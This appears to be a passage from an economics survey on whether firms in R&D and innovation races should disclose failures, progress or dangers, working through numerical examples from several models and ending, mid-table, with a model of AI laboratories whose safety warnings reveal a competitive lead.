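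The table suggests that the firms could avoid the wasteful coin tosses if they knew which of them would disclose. Neither would then want to change its policy at any reward between 0 and 0.133, because the open firm would lose its reward by going silent and the silent firm would lose more than it gained by disclosing. A tiny subsidy would then secure the full 0.067. The figure of 0.067 for the best subsidy therefore applies only if the firms cannot use history, size, an agreement or anything else to settle who should disclose.

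### A rule that applies to both firms

Most disclosure laws treat all firms alike. Suppose one firm discloses none of its failures and the other discloses half, and a new rule makes each disclose an additional half of its failures. The first then discloses half and the second all. The gap between their disclosure rates stays the same, but both firms learn faster and the race speeds up. With L = 0, welfare falls from 0.033 to 0.027.

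It can also rise, because the rival's news is most useful to the secretive firm in the middle of the race, when each firm has an even chance of having found the problem with a bad project. Before then the rival has found little to report, and afterwards the secretive firm's own tests have probably exposed a bad project already. In a winner-takes-all race, firms invest before the news is most useful, so a rule that hurries them leaves the rival with even less to report. When second place pays well, they invest after that point, so hurrying them brings them closer to it.

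In the example, the turning point, L0, is 0.1. When L is below 0.1, any increase that keeps the gap fixed lowers welfare. With a gap of one half, welfare rises and then falls if L is between 0.1 and 0.175, and rises throughout if L is above 0.175.

| Payoff to second place (L) | Confidence at which equally open firms invest | Bad projects they fund | Effect of the rule on welfare | Best subsidy (D) |
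|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 67% | −0.006 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 50% | −0.002 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 33% | +0.004 | 0.067 |
| 0.3 | 86% | 17% | +0.008 | 0.042 |

The best subsidy for disclosure rises and then falls as the payoff for second place grows. A modest payoff makes the open firm less eager to invest, which gives the secretive firm more time to use its advantage. Secrecy becomes more tempting, so the planner has to offer a larger subsidy to get any firm to disclose. Once the payoff is large, firms care less about having an advantage, and a smaller subsidy is enough.

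This result is only a limited guide to actual mandates. The rule in the table preserves the gap between the firms, whereas a law requiring every firm to publish every failure would close it. In the example, such a law would produce a loss of 0.033 relative to the starting point, whether L is 0 or 0.2. The law would change nothing if the firms had been equally secretive to begin with.

The other limit is that a gap-preserving rule is certain to reduce welfare under winner-takes-all only if the project is promising or cheap enough. Bobtcheff and colleagues assume this by requiring the ratio p0(1−I) / [(1−p0)I] to exceed one half. The ratio is 0.67 here, but it was 0.43 in the earlier example, where the project cost 0.7. In that example, the same kind of rule would have raised welfare until the more secretive firm disclosed 29% of its failures.

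### Soften the prize, then promote disclosure

Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that policy should deal with winner-takes-all rewards first and promote transparency only once competition is less severe. The table supports the first recommendation more strongly than the second. Raising L from 0 to 0.2 halves the share of bad projects that firms fund, while the disclosure rule changes welfare by less than 0.01 in every row.

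Welfare in the model counts L as new value, which overstates the policy's benefit. But if the government pays the loser 0.2 whenever the project turns out to be good, welfare for equally open firms rises from 0 to 0.1 even after subtracting these payments. This is more than the best possible disclosure arrangement achieves under winner-takes-all. Transferring 0.1 from the winner to the loser would work just as well, because firms would again wait until they were 75% confident.

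The 2021 version ranks the policies in the same order by counting harm to outsiders. Suppose a failed investment harms outsiders by 0.2. Under winner-takes-all, firms invest at 60% confidence, and the average investment makes society 0.08 worse off, so the planner prefers secrecy. If second place pays more than 0.1, firms wait for more than 67% confidence, so the average investment benefits society and disclosure is the better policy. Bobtcheff and colleagues also find that, with a positive interest rate and a payoff for second place, even identical firms earn more under full disclosure than under full secrecy.

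The main danger in softening the prize is that no firm will go first. As L approaches 0.4 in the example, firms need to be almost certain before they will go first, and at L = 0.39 two secretive firms would wait at least five years. This counts as an improvement in the model because waiting and testing are free. In *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, Denicolò and Franzoni (2010) consider harms that the model omits. They ask whether an inventor should have to share the market with others who independently make the same invention, and argue that sharing can turn a race into a waiting game, weaken the incentive to innovate and encourage firms to duplicate research. Taking these effects into account, they find winner-takes-all preferable in a broad set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

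Whether softer prizes go well with disclosure also depends on what firms disclose. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies a designer who wants to maximise innovation when contestants are unsure that success is possible. If every success is announced immediately, the best prize is winner-takes-all, but sharing the prize equally and hiding successes can do better. Halac's explanation, reported in a Columbia Business School article, is that contestants become pessimistic when they hear of no success, and hiding the results keeps them from giving up too soon. Prize sharing therefore goes with secrecy in that model and with openness in the race, which makes sense because the designer is worried about too little effort, while the racing firms invest on too little evidence.

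### Why a firm might lobby for a mandate

When L = 0.2, the gap-preserving rule raises the more secretive firm's profit from 0.133 to 0.137, which gives that firm a reason to lobby for stricter disclosure. The open firm earns 0.1 with or without the rule, so it has no reason to support or oppose it. The secretive firm would oppose a rule that closed the gap, unless the reward were large.

Bobtcheff and colleagues liken this to raising a rival's costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, observed that a mandatory product standard may shut out competitors while costing its backer almost nothing. The comparison is loose because the disclosure rule does not reduce the rival's profit. If there is no reward for disclosure, the lobbyist's gain equals the gain in welfare.

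A reward breaks that link. Suppose L = 0 and D = 0.03, and the rule again raises the secretive firm's disclosure rate from 0 to one half and the open firm's from one half to one. The secretive firm's profit rises from 0.033 to 0.035, and the open firm's from 0.0075 to 0.015. Both firms would support the rule even though it lowers welfare by 0.006, because the public pays for the extra rewards.

Companies do lobby for rules that bind them. Macedoni and Weinberger suggest in *Lobbying for Regulations* that large firms do this because they can bear compliance costs that drive out smaller ones. Using over 20,000 lobbying reports, they find that firms at the 75th percentile of sales are 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive regulation than firms at the 25th. This is evidence for the cost mechanism, but it doesn't show that firms lobby for disclosure to learn faster than their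 rivals.

### What the results depend on

The subsidy results depend on firms committing to a disclosure policy before they know what they will find. A firm that has found a failure has left the race, so it has no advantage to protect and would disclose for any reward. If firms could decide at that point, even a tiny subsidy would make both disclose fully, and welfare in the winner-takes-all example would be zero. Bobtcheff and colleagues acknowledge that commitment is restrictive, but use it because it explains why disclosure is costly without assuming a cost directly.

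Darrough (1993) treats the two decisions separately for two firms competing in an ordinary market. Firms that compete on quantity would not commit in advance to share what they know about demand, and firms that compete on price would not commit to share what they know about their costs. Darrough also notes that a mandate adds nothing if firms would disclose anyway. The results about unequal disclosure and uniform rules hold without commitment if something else, such as the law or the habits of a field, fixes each firm's disclosure rate and the rival knows that rate.

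Every benefit of disclosure depends on failures being verifiable. If a firm could invent a failure, it would always announce that the project was hopeless to scare off its rival. Nobody would believe the announcement, so the outcome would be the same as if both firms were fully secretive. A planner who paid for unverified failures would also pay for false ones. Verification is less of a problem for a counterexample that anyone can check than for a laboratory's report that an experiment did not work.

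Bobtcheff and colleagues work out unequal disclosure only for two firms. Their reasoning about identical firms suggests that in a larger winner-takes-all race the profit would survive only if one firm were more secretive than all the rest, because two equally well-informed firms would compete it away. The profit would also shrink as the number of open firms grew, because they learn from one another and soon become a threat to the silent firm. Extending the calculation above gives the silent firm a profit of 0.037 against two open firms and 0.009 against nine. The case for unequal disclosure therefore looks weaker when there are many firms, and a regulator would also have to choose which one could stay silent.

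The best subsidy is D = 0.067 if transferring money from taxpayers to firms costs nothing. At that level, the planner expects to pay out 0.033 per race, as much as the gain in welfare. If raising each unit of tax wastes another 0.3, the best subsidy falls to 0.051, firms disclose 38% of the time, and the welfare gain is 0.026. Some of this spending achieves nothing, because the planner in the model pays firms for a failure even when everyone already knows that the project is bad.

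## Models in which firms learn from who stays and who quits

In Bobtcheff and colleagues' race between identical firms, disclosing failures makes firms invest sooner and leaves total profit at zero. Firms can invest at any time and risk being preempted, and only bad projects produce conclusive news. Other economists have changed these assumptions, and some of their models produce the opposite results, in which firms may move too late or disclosure may make them better off.

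### Waiting for someone else to go first

*Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) models investment without a race. Each firm's payoff depends only on its own action and the state of the world, so a firm loses nothing when a rival invests first. But each firm has some private information, which it reveals by investing. Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper give the example of a recession. A firm that spots a promising project has some evidence that the economy is recovering, but it might do better to wait and see whether others invest. If every firm waits, none of them learns anything and the recession continues.

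Suppose, for example, that there is an even chance that the recession is over. Each of two firms has an 80% chance of spotting an opportunity if it is over and a 40% chance if it isn't. Investing costs 0.6 and pays 1 if the recession is over and nothing otherwise.

A firm that spots an opportunity is 67% confident that the recession is over, so investing immediately gives it an expected profit of 0.067. If it knew whether the other firm had an opportunity too, it would be 80% confident if the other did and 40% confident if the other didn't. It would then invest only if the other firm had an opportunity, and its expected profit would double to 0.133.

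Waiting one period reduces the payoff by 10%. If the other firm always invested as soon as it could, waiting to see what it did would be worth 0.12, so waiting would be better. But if the other firm always waited, a firm would learn nothing by waiting. In equilibrium, each firm with an opportunity therefore invests immediately with probability 56%. If it waits and sees the other invest, it invests too. Otherwise, its confidence falls to 59% and it gives up. When both firms have an opportunity, there is a 20% chance that both wait and then give up, even though their combined evidence would justify investing.

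Each firm expects to make 0.067, the same as if it could learn nothing from the other, because delay wipes out the gain from learning. The rush to be first does the same in the bad-news race, but here disclosure solves the problem. If the firms told each other what they had seen, they would invest at once when their combined information justified it and earn the full 0.133. They would be willing to share because neither firm's investment harms the other.

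Chamley and Gale find that, beyond some point, adding firms only increases the number that delay, so more firms do not necessarily mean more learning. With many firms, investment stays low for a period and then either surges or collapses.

### When each firm has its own invention

Hopenhayn and Squintani's *Preemption Games with Private Information* keeps the race but allows the value to be private. Each of two firms works on its own invention, which improves by random amounts at random times, and keeps its progress secret. Research costs money for as long as it lasts. Either firm can end the race by patenting what it has, and a firm is always better off patenting first than having its rival do so.

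The winner's reward depends only on the quality of its own invention. A firm therefore learns nothing from a rival's silence about what it would win, and there is no winner's curse. But the longer the race lasts, the more progress the rival has probably made and the closer it probably is to patenting, so the risk of losing rises. Each firm therefore lowers its standards over time and ends up patenting inventions that, earlier in the race, it would have kept working on.

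If progress were public, the firms would lower their standards at the start. A firm that sees its rival getting close to patenting wants to patent just before it, and the rival, expecting this, wants to patent earlier still. The game then has several equilibria, but even in the one where the firms wait longest, the race ends sooner on average than under secrecy.

Secrecy also delays investment in the bad-news race, but there it doesn't make identical firms any richer. Here the firms benefit from the delay. When each firm's progress affects only its own payoff, firms patent too early compared with a team that pools its information and shares the profits, and disclosure would make them patent even earlier. Customers might still prefer disclosure because they would get new products sooner.

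Stronger patents can slow this race because, while they make the current invention more valuable, they also make it more rewarding to wait for the next improvement. They tend to delay patenting when research is expensive compared with developing the finished product, and to speed it up when research is cheap.

### Good news, bad news and when to quit

The firms in these models choose when to take a reward they could take at any time. In many research races, there is no reward to take until someone makes a discovery, and each firm must decide when to give up.

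A period without news also means something different. In the bad-news race, a firm that finds nothing grows more confident. If the news is a breakthrough that only a good project can produce, a firm that finds nothing grows less confident. Bai allows for both kinds of news. Suppose a good project produces a breakthrough at hazard rate a, and a bad one produces a breakdown at hazard rate b. While a firm finds nothing, its belief p that the project is good changes at the rate

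(b − a) × p × (1 − p)

A firm's confidence rises if breakdowns would come faster than breakthroughs, falls if they would come more slowly, and stays the same if the rates are equal.

A rival's inactivity is discouraging in the bad-news race, whereas its persistence is encouraging in a race for a breakthrough, because a firm that is still paying for research must still think it worthwhile.

*Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) shows that this encouragement can keep firms going for too long. Two firms pay for research until one succeeds and takes the prize, or until they quit. Neither knows how promising the project is, but each starts with a private, imperfect signal. During the race, each sees only whether the other has succeeded or quit, and a firm that quits cannot return.

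Suppose half of all projects are feasible, and each firm's signal is a score between 0 and 1. Feasible projects tend to score high and infeasible ones low, with densities at score z of 2z and 2(1−z) respectively. Each firm succeeds on a feasible project at a hazard rate of 1 a year, and research is worth its cost as long as the firm is at least 20% confident that the project is feasible.

A score of 0.5 is neutral, so a firm with that score starts 50% confident. In equilibrium, firms with lower scores quit sooner. When the firm is considering quitting, it can therefore infer that a rival still in the race scored at least 0.5. Had it known this at the start, it would have been 75% confident. Confidence takes 1.24 years without success to fall from 75% to 20%, so the firm plans to stay that long.

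Now suppose the rival scored slightly below 0.5 and quits just before then. The firm learns that the rival's score was neutral too, and its confidence drops from 20% to 8%. It quits at once and wishes it had quit after 0.69 years, when two firms that knew both scores would have done so. This is the survivor's curse, in which each firm stayed because the other did, although neither had good evidence.

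A firm can also make the opposite mistake and leave too early. If the rival had scored 0.9 and both firms had known both scores, they would have worked side by side for 1.79 years. Without that knowledge, the firm with the neutral score leaves after 1.24 years, and its better-informed rival carries on alone until 2.34 years have passed. If neither succeeds, the firms do the same total amount of research in both cases, but in the second they do some of it later than they should. Moscarini and Squintani call the early leaver's regret the "quitter's curse".

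The signals determine which mistake matters more. In a draft of the article, Moscarini and Squintani (2003) find that firms do too much research when their signals are similar and postpone research when their signals are far apart. In a later draft (2007), they find that the discounted amount of research is too low overall if the planner is impatient enough, because a more impatient planner minds the postponement more.

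Making the signals public would remove both curses. It would also lead firms with different costs to quit at different times, whereas with private signals they may quit almost together. Moscarini and Squintani therefore suggest that simultaneous exits by dissimilar firms could be a sign of private information. Their example is massively parallel "fifth generation" computing, which research programmes in Japan, the United States and Europe took up in the 1980s and dropped in the early 1990s. But it was publicly known that the few machines they produced sold badly, so the programmes might have ended together without any survivor's curse.

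### Why the worse-informed firm can win more often

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, study a similar race between an incumbent and a startup with the same costs, abilities and prize. Each firm receives a private signal that is either good or bad, and the incumbent's signal is more accurate. Each firm sees if the other quits. Awaya and Krishna find an equilibrium in which the startup wins at least as often as the incumbent, and more often under a condition explained below.

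Suppose half of all projects are feasible. The incumbent's signal is right 90% of the time and the startup's 60% of the time. The prize is worth 100, research costs each active firm 12 a year, and a firm working on a feasible project succeeds at a hazard rate of 1 a year. Research then breaks even when a firm is 12% confident that the project is feasible. The table shows what the firms do as long as neither has succeeded.

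| Incumbent's signal | Startup's signal | Share of races | Chance the project is feasible | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 29% | 93.1% | Both work for up to 2.30 years |
| Good | Bad | 21% | 85.7% | Both work for up to 1.89 years |
| Bad | Good | 21% | 14.3% | The startup works alone for up to 0.20 years |
| Bad | Bad | 29% | 6.9% | Both give up immediately |

After a bad signal, the incumbent is 10% confident and quits before spending anything. The startup sees this and infers that the incumbent's signal was bad. If its own signal was also bad, it quits too. If its signal was good, its confidence falls from 60% to 14.3%, which is still above 12%, so it continues alone for about ten weeks. In every other case the firms work for equal lengths of time and are equally likely to win, so the startup's whole advantage comes from these ten weeks.

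The incumbent could stay in the race to find out what the startup knows, but it would learn this too late to use it. A startup with a bad signal is still 40% confident at first, becomes more confident when it sees the incumbent stay, and would quit only after 1.89 years. Even if the incumbent knew from the beginning that the startup's signal was good, it would want to work for only 0.10 years.

The startup has much more to gain from watching its rival. The incumbent's signal can move an optimistic startup's belief from 60% to 14.3% or 93.1%, while the startup's signal can move a pessimistic incumbent's belief only from 10% to 6.9% or 14.3%. In this example, the startup also gets the incumbent's information immediately.

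Out of 1,000 races, the startup wins 227 and the incumbent 222. The difference is small, but Awaya and Krishna's result is about which firm wins more often. The difference would be 45 races if the signals were 70% and 65% accurate and the break-even belief were 30%. But when the two firms are almost equally well informed, there can also be a mirror-image equilibrium in which the incumbent learns more and wins more. When the gap in accuracy is large, as in the main example, the only possible outcome is that the startup wins more.

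The startup's signal also has to be at least about 55% accurate. Otherwise, a favorable signal would not raise the startup's confidence above 12% after the incumbent quit, so both firms would quit together and win equally often. The same would happen if the incumbent's signal were perfect.

The incumbent would still be worse off knowing less, because each firm's profit rises with the accuracy of its own signal. Awaya and Krishna find that an incumbent would lose by replacing its experienced researchers with new PhDs who have no idea whether the project is feasible.

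Awaya and Krishna suggest that the model could explain why startups sometimes look overconfident. In the model, a startup that pursues a project after a better-informed company has dropped it has already taken that exit into account, though an outsider might conclude that the startup is fooling itself. They also offer the model as one possible explanation for why new firms so often displace old ones, as happened repeatedly in the disk-drive industry. They cite an estimate that about 60% of the turnover there came instead from incumbents' reluctance to replace products they were already profiting from, and the rest could have many explanations.

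To check that learning from exits drives their result, Awaya and Krishna hide the exits, so the startup cannot tell when the incumbent has rejected a project. The startup then works for up to 0.86 years even with a bad signal, and for up to 1.32 years with a good one. An incumbent with a good signal works for up to 3.08 years. The next table gives the results for the example, ignoring interest.

| What firms can see | Incumbent wins | Startup wins | Incumbent's profit | Startup's profit |
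|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exits only | 22.2% | 22.7% | 18.27 | 18.31 |
| Neither exits nor signals | 24.4% | 23.3% | 19.6 | 14.2 |
| Both firms' signals | 22.4% | 22.4% | 18.29 | 18.29 |

When exits are hidden, the incumbent wins more often in this example. It also earns more than the startup, and Awaya and Krishna prove that this profit ranking holds in general. A firm succeeds in 48% of races instead of 45%, but the firms' combined profit falls from 36.6 to 33.8 because the startup spends so much on projects that the incumbent has already rejected. The incumbent would therefore want to hide its exit, while the startup would welcome a rule that made the incumbent disclose it.

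Awaya and Krishna compare the race with a planner who knows both signals and maximises the firms' joint profit. In general, the firms over-invest by pursuing some projects that the planner would drop sooner or never start. In the main example they do not over-invest, because a pessimistic incumbent never starts, and the only loss is delay. When the incumbent's signal is bad and the startup's is good, the planner would have both firms work for 0.10 years instead of leaving the startup to work alone for 0.20 years.

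If research cost only 8 a year, the break-even belief would be 8%, and an incumbent with a bad signal would start work at 10% confidence. If the startup's signal was bad too, the true chance would be 6.9% and the planner would do nothing. But both firms would work for up to 0.12 years, spending 1.95 on average for a 1.5% chance of winning 100. The planner counts this as waste, although it might be worthwhile if society gained much more than 100 from the invention.

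Publishing both signals would lead the firms to do exactly what the planner wants. A year of research on a feasible project has the same chance of success whichever firm does it, and whether or not the other is working too. So once both firms have the same information, each wants to stop when its research is no longer worthwhile for the two of them together. Unlike in the bad-news race, they can't use shared information to invest earlier, because they have nothing to patent until somebody succeeds.

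### Dead ends that rivals repeat

In the bad-news race, a firm that finds a failure leaves, so it gains nothing by hiding the failure. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) adds a second line of research that the firm can switch to. Two firms start on a risky line, which leads either to a valuable discovery or to a dead end, while a safe line offers a smaller but certain prize. Only successes are public, so a firm that hits a dead end can switch to the safe line without its rival learning of either the dead end or the switch. The firm wants its rival to stay on the dead end for as long as possible.

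Results arrive equally fast from good and bad risky lines, so a firm learns nothing from its own lack of results. It does learn from its rival's silence. If the rival had made a discovery, everyone would know, so a long silence suggests that the rival has found a dead end. If a firm starts with belief μ and its rival gets results at rate λ, then after t months without news its belief is

μ / [1 + (1−μ)λt]

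Akcigit and Liu illustrate the model with rough figures for drug research. The risky drug has a one-in-six chance of working and is worth $1.4 billion if it does, while the safe one is worth $87 million. The stronger firm gets results at a rate of 6.5% a month and the weaker firm at 2.6%. After 36 months of silence, the weaker firm's belief that the risky drug works has fallen from 16.7% to 5.6%. A result on the risky line is then worth $79 million to it on average, less than the safe drug, so it switches to the safe line.

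A planner would keep both firms on the risky line until one found something, and then move both to the safe line. Each competing firm instead wastes time on dead ends that the other has already found, which is over-investment in bad projects. The weaker firm may also abandon a risky line that neither has yet resolved, which is under-investment in a project that might be good. In the drug example, competing firms spend 14.9 years of research and $499 million on each successful risky drug, compared with 11 years and $382 million under the planner.

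Most of the welfare loss from hiding dead ends occurs even if the prize on the safe line is tiny. If the prize is worth only $1 more than the cost of pursuing it, the loss is $19.3 million, or 12% of what the planner could achieve. If the prize were worth nothing after costs, the firms would lose nothing by sharing their dead ends.

Making dead ends public restores the planner's outcome. Akcigit and Liu also design a scheme in which a firm pays its rival, through a mediator, for reporting a dead end. When the safe prize is worth $10 million after costs, $4.7 million is enough to get the weaker firm to report, and $1.8 million the stronger firm. When the prize is worth $1, 50 cents and 20 cents are enough. The scheme needs no taxpayer money, unlike Bobtcheff and colleagues' subsidy for disclosed failures.

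These sums are small because firms in the model have only one reason to keep quiet about a dead end. Real companies may also worry that reporting a failure will reveal their methods or their plans for other products. The scheme requires proof that a dead end is real, and the right payments depend on details that a mediator would struggle to know. Akcigit and Liu do not present it as a practical proposal.

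### Publishing before the breakthrough

Scientists can often publish a modest result now or keep working in the hope of a better one. *The Effects of Rivalry on Scientific Progress under Public vs Private Learning* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2023) models this choice when researchers don't know whether a better result exists. Two researchers each run one experiment per period. An experiment produces nothing, a mundane result or, if the project allows it, a breakthrough. The first researcher to publish takes all the credit, and if both publish together, the better result wins.

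Every mundane result makes a breakthrough look less likely, so this is a model of learning from good news. But pessimism leads to earlier publication here, whereas it leads a firm to quit the race to invent a product.

Rivalry makes the researchers publish too early. Suppose a mundane result is worth 1, a breakthrough is worth 20, and waiting one period reduces the value by 5%. Two cooperating researchers who already have a mundane result should continue if the chance of a breakthrough in the next period is at least 0.28%. A competing researcher who expects both of them to publish next period should continue only if that chance is at least 5.8%, because she gets all the credit if she publishes now but only half of it on average if she waits.

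If researchers can see each other's results, this problem could get better or worse. As in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, a researcher may fear a rival more when the rival's progress is visible. But when they share results, both know how much evidence there is against a breakthrough, so they can coordinate on when to stop. When results are private, each has to guess how many mundane results the other has and how soon the other will settle for one.

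Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues find that making results public can prolong research and raise welfare. This tends to happen when researchers are very unsure whether a breakthrough is possible, breakthroughs are rare even on good projects, and experiments often fail. If experiments never failed, keeping results private would make no difference. A breakthrough would end the race, so a researcher who saw a rival carry on would know that the rival's latest experiment had produced another mundane result.

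The next table compares these models with the bad-news race. The third column gives what rivals observe without any additional disclosure.

| Model | Type of news | What rivals observe | Distortion | Effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobtcheff and colleagues, identical firms | Bad news about a shared project | Investments and some failures | Firms invest too early and in too many bad projects | Investment comes sooner; total profit stays at zero |
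| Chamley and Gale | Private signals at the start | Investments | Firms invest too late or not at all | Helps; firms have no reason to hide what they know |
| *Preemption Games with Private Information* | Progress on a firm's own invention | Whether the rival has patented | Firms patent too early, when values are private | Firms patent even earlier and earn less |
| Moscarini and Squintani | Good news, after private signals | Successes and exits | Too much research if signals are similar; delayed research if they differ | Removes the regret about quitting too late or too early |
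| Awaya and Krishna | Good news, after signals of unequal accuracy | Successes and exits | Some poor projects last too long; some research comes late | Publishing signals gives the planner's outcome |
| Akcigit and Liu | Discoveries and dead ends, equally fast | Successes | Firms repeat dead ends; the weaker firm may leave a good project | Publishing dead ends gives the planner's outcome |
| Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues | Good news; mundane results discourage | Whether the rival has published | Researchers publish too early | Can lengthen research and raise welfare when breakthroughs are uncertain and rare |

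## Whether firms choose to announce progress, failure or danger

In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, firms commit to a disclosure policy before they know what they will find. A firm that decides after seeing the evidence also has to consider what an announcement would reveal about its own position.

Announcing progress can discourage a rival that is too far behind, or it can encourage the rival by showing that the goal is feasible and worth pursuing.

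### Discouraging a rival that is behind

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) studies two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm chooses its effort at every moment, and that effort is the hazard rate of its next breakthrough.

Suppose the patent is worth 100, the interest rate is 10%, and working at a hazard rate of e costs 100e² a year. If each firm could see the other's progress, they would work at these rates:

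| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has no breakthrough | 0.17 a year | 0.12 a year |
| Firm has one breakthrough | 0.26 a year | 0.36 a year |

A rival's success discourages a firm that has had no success of its own, because that firm will probably lose. But if the firm has made as much progress as its rival, the same news makes it work harder, because both are now one step from the prize.

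Suppose progress is private, but a firm can prove it has made a breakthrough without giving away the technology. Kocourek's examples are SpaceX's rocket launches and a Samsung video of a folding phone. Revealing a breakthrough slows a rival that has none. But if the rival has one too, or makes one later, it will work harder than if it hadn't known. The rival will also keep its own progress secret from then on, so the firm that revealed its breakthrough ends up knowing less than its rival.

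Firms therefore gain from revealing when the rival is likely to stay behind for a long time, as happens when research is difficult. Kocourek measures difficulty by what a firm with no rival could expect to earn. If this is less than 26.3% of the patent's value, firms reveal their first breakthrough at once unless the rival has already done so. If it is more than 34.8%, they never reveal. Between these thresholds, each firm would rather the other went first, so they randomise for a while and then stop revealing. A firm with no rival would earn about 23 in the example, so the firms would reveal.

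Kocourek found these thresholds numerically, and they depend on the shape of the cost function. In the same calculations, the firms' expected profit is higher when they may choose whether to reveal than when they must, and at least as high as when they cannot. The differences are roughly half a percent.

Kocourek and Kováč returned to the question in a 2026 working paper with the same title. According to Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), they work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Ding also describes *Strategic disclosure in R&D races* by Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in which reaching a milestone shows both that the project is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. Firms disclose the milestone when the evidence of their lead has the stronger effect.

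Baik and Kim, in *Duopoly firms' decisions on disclosing their R&D investment information* (2025), study the disclosure of R&D spending rather than results, and assume that firms commit in advance. Ding reports that both firms choose to disclose, whether they compete on quantity or price.

### Showing that the goal can be reached

In Kocourek's model, firms know that the research can succeed. When firms don't know this, news of a success can keep a rival from giving up.

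*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) models a project with two stages, such as designing a new engine and then the aircraft that uses it. Nobody knows whether the first stage is feasible. A firm that solves it can announce the solution and take the credit, but its rival can then use the solution to start on the second stage. If the rival has secretly solved the first stage too, the two firms share the credit.

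Suppose the first stage has an even chance of being feasible. Working on it costs each firm 15 a year, and if it is feasible, each firm solves it at a hazard rate of 1 a year. The second stage is free and takes a firm two years on average. Credit for the first stage is worth 60, and the final product is worth 40.

Announcing a first-stage solution before the rival has one is worth 80, which is 60 for the credit plus an even chance of winning 40. Hiding it is worth 100 if the rival gives up or loses the race before solving the first stage, and 50 on average if the rival solves it in time. A firm should therefore hide its solution if the rival has less than a 40% chance of solving the first stage in time.

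That chance depends on how long the rival will keep trying. In equilibrium, a firm that has found nothing and heard nothing quits after 12 months, when it is 19% confident that the first stage is feasible. A firm that succeeds in the first 4.6 months announces its success, because the rival still has plenty of time to catch up. A firm that succeeds later says nothing and waits for the rival to quit. Song and Zhao prove that the only symmetric equilibrium always has this pattern. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) also finds that firms announce early successes and suppress late ones, in a two-stage race where firms are unsure about each other's type as well as about the project.

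Silence can harm society, because a firm may abandon a feasible project just after its rival has solved the hardest part. Song and Zhao find that when the first stage is probably feasible but expensive, a project can be more likely to succeed with one firm than with two, because two competitors may both quit too soon for fear that they are already behind.

### Patenting an intermediate step or hiding it

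A patent changes this calculation because it lets a firm reveal its technology and still charge for its use. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, give the example of messenger RNA, which some companies used to develop COVID-19 vaccines while others relied on an older method. In their model, each of two firms can develop a product with the old technology or look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and offer the rival a licence, or keep it secret.

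A firm that keeps secret that it has the new technology benefits if its rival wastes time looking for it. If the rival knew, it might stop looking and rush to finish the product with the old technology. Because the rival has this alternative, it will also pay less for a licence.

A firm that keeps a discovery secret risks its rival finding the technology too and patenting it first. Some countries protect the first firm with a prior-use defence, which lets it continue using what it had already discovered. A stronger defence makes it safer to hide a discovery.

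Suppose developing the product takes eight years on average with the old technology and one year with the new one, which takes five years to find. Each firm spends 5 a year. The next table shows what a firm can expect after finding the new technology if its rival has not.

| Value of winning | Patent and license | Keep secret, full prior-use defence | Keep secret, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88.3 | 87.1 | 80.3 |
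| 300 | 266.1 | 270.4 | 250.6 |

With a full prior-use defence, the firm patents the technology when the prize is 100 and keeps it secret when the prize is 300. A larger prize makes the old technology more worthwhile for the rival, which lowers the price of a licence relative to the prize. Without the defence, the firm patents in both cases. Kim and Poggi conclude that very large rewards and a strong prior-use defence can together slow innovation, because firms stop sharing what they find. The firms' combined payoff would be highest if the first to find the technology always licensed it.

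### Why a bare claim of failure carries no weight

Kocourek assumes that firms cannot credibly reveal a lack of progress, because a firm can prove progress by showing a working prototype but has no similar way to prove that it has made none. In the patent example, a firm with one breakthrough would like to appear to have none, because a rival that also has one would then cut its effort from 0.36 to 0.26.

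An unsupported claim of failure is no more believable, because any firm could invent one to scare off its rival. Firms that haven't failed are the most eager to make the claim, since a firm that has failed gains little from its rival's exit and, in Akcigit and Liu's model, would rather the rival kept working on the dead end. A rival should therefore respond only to evidence it can check, or to an action that a firm with a promising project wouldn't take, such as selling the equipment needed to continue.

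An unsupported claim of danger has the same weakness, since a laboratory could invent a risk to make its rival slow down. Ding avoids this problem by assuming that a laboratory can warn of a danger only with evidence that others can verify. Even then, a truthful warning can make the rival speed up.

### How a safety warning reveals a lead

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders learned from the announcement that they had to act, and competitors learned that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. Ding uses this case to introduce a model of a laboratory, its defenders and one rival.

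The laboratory evaluates its AI system and finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability 20% of the time. Danger is more common in advanced projects, so if the laboratory finds such evidence, there is a 70% chance that it has also reached a milestone that puts it ahead, compared with 10% if it finds none. It can publish a warning that proves the danger without directly revealing the milestone. Defenders then take precautions, such as patching software.

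The rival sees only whether there is a warning. It then either keeps to its schedule or brings forward its next big investment, which Ding calls pursuit. Pursuit is worth 10 to the rival if the laboratory is advanced, because the rival might still catch up, and nothing otherwise. It costs 3, plus another 3 if the danger is confirmed, since rushing is then riskier. After a warning, the rival gains 4 from pursuit if the laboratory is advanced and loses 6 if it is not, so it breaks even when it is 60% sure that the laboratory is advanced. Without news, it would be only 22% sure and would keep to its schedule.

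A warning brings the laboratory a return of 4, including its benefit from the defenders' precautions and any reward for reporting. Validating the evidence and removing sensitive details costs the laboratory an amount between 0 and 12, with all values equally likely. If the rival pursues, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses 1, because an advanced laboratory's lead is more valuable.

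The rival can't have a fixed response to warnings, as the table shows.

| How often the rival pursues after a warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory | Rival's average gain from pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
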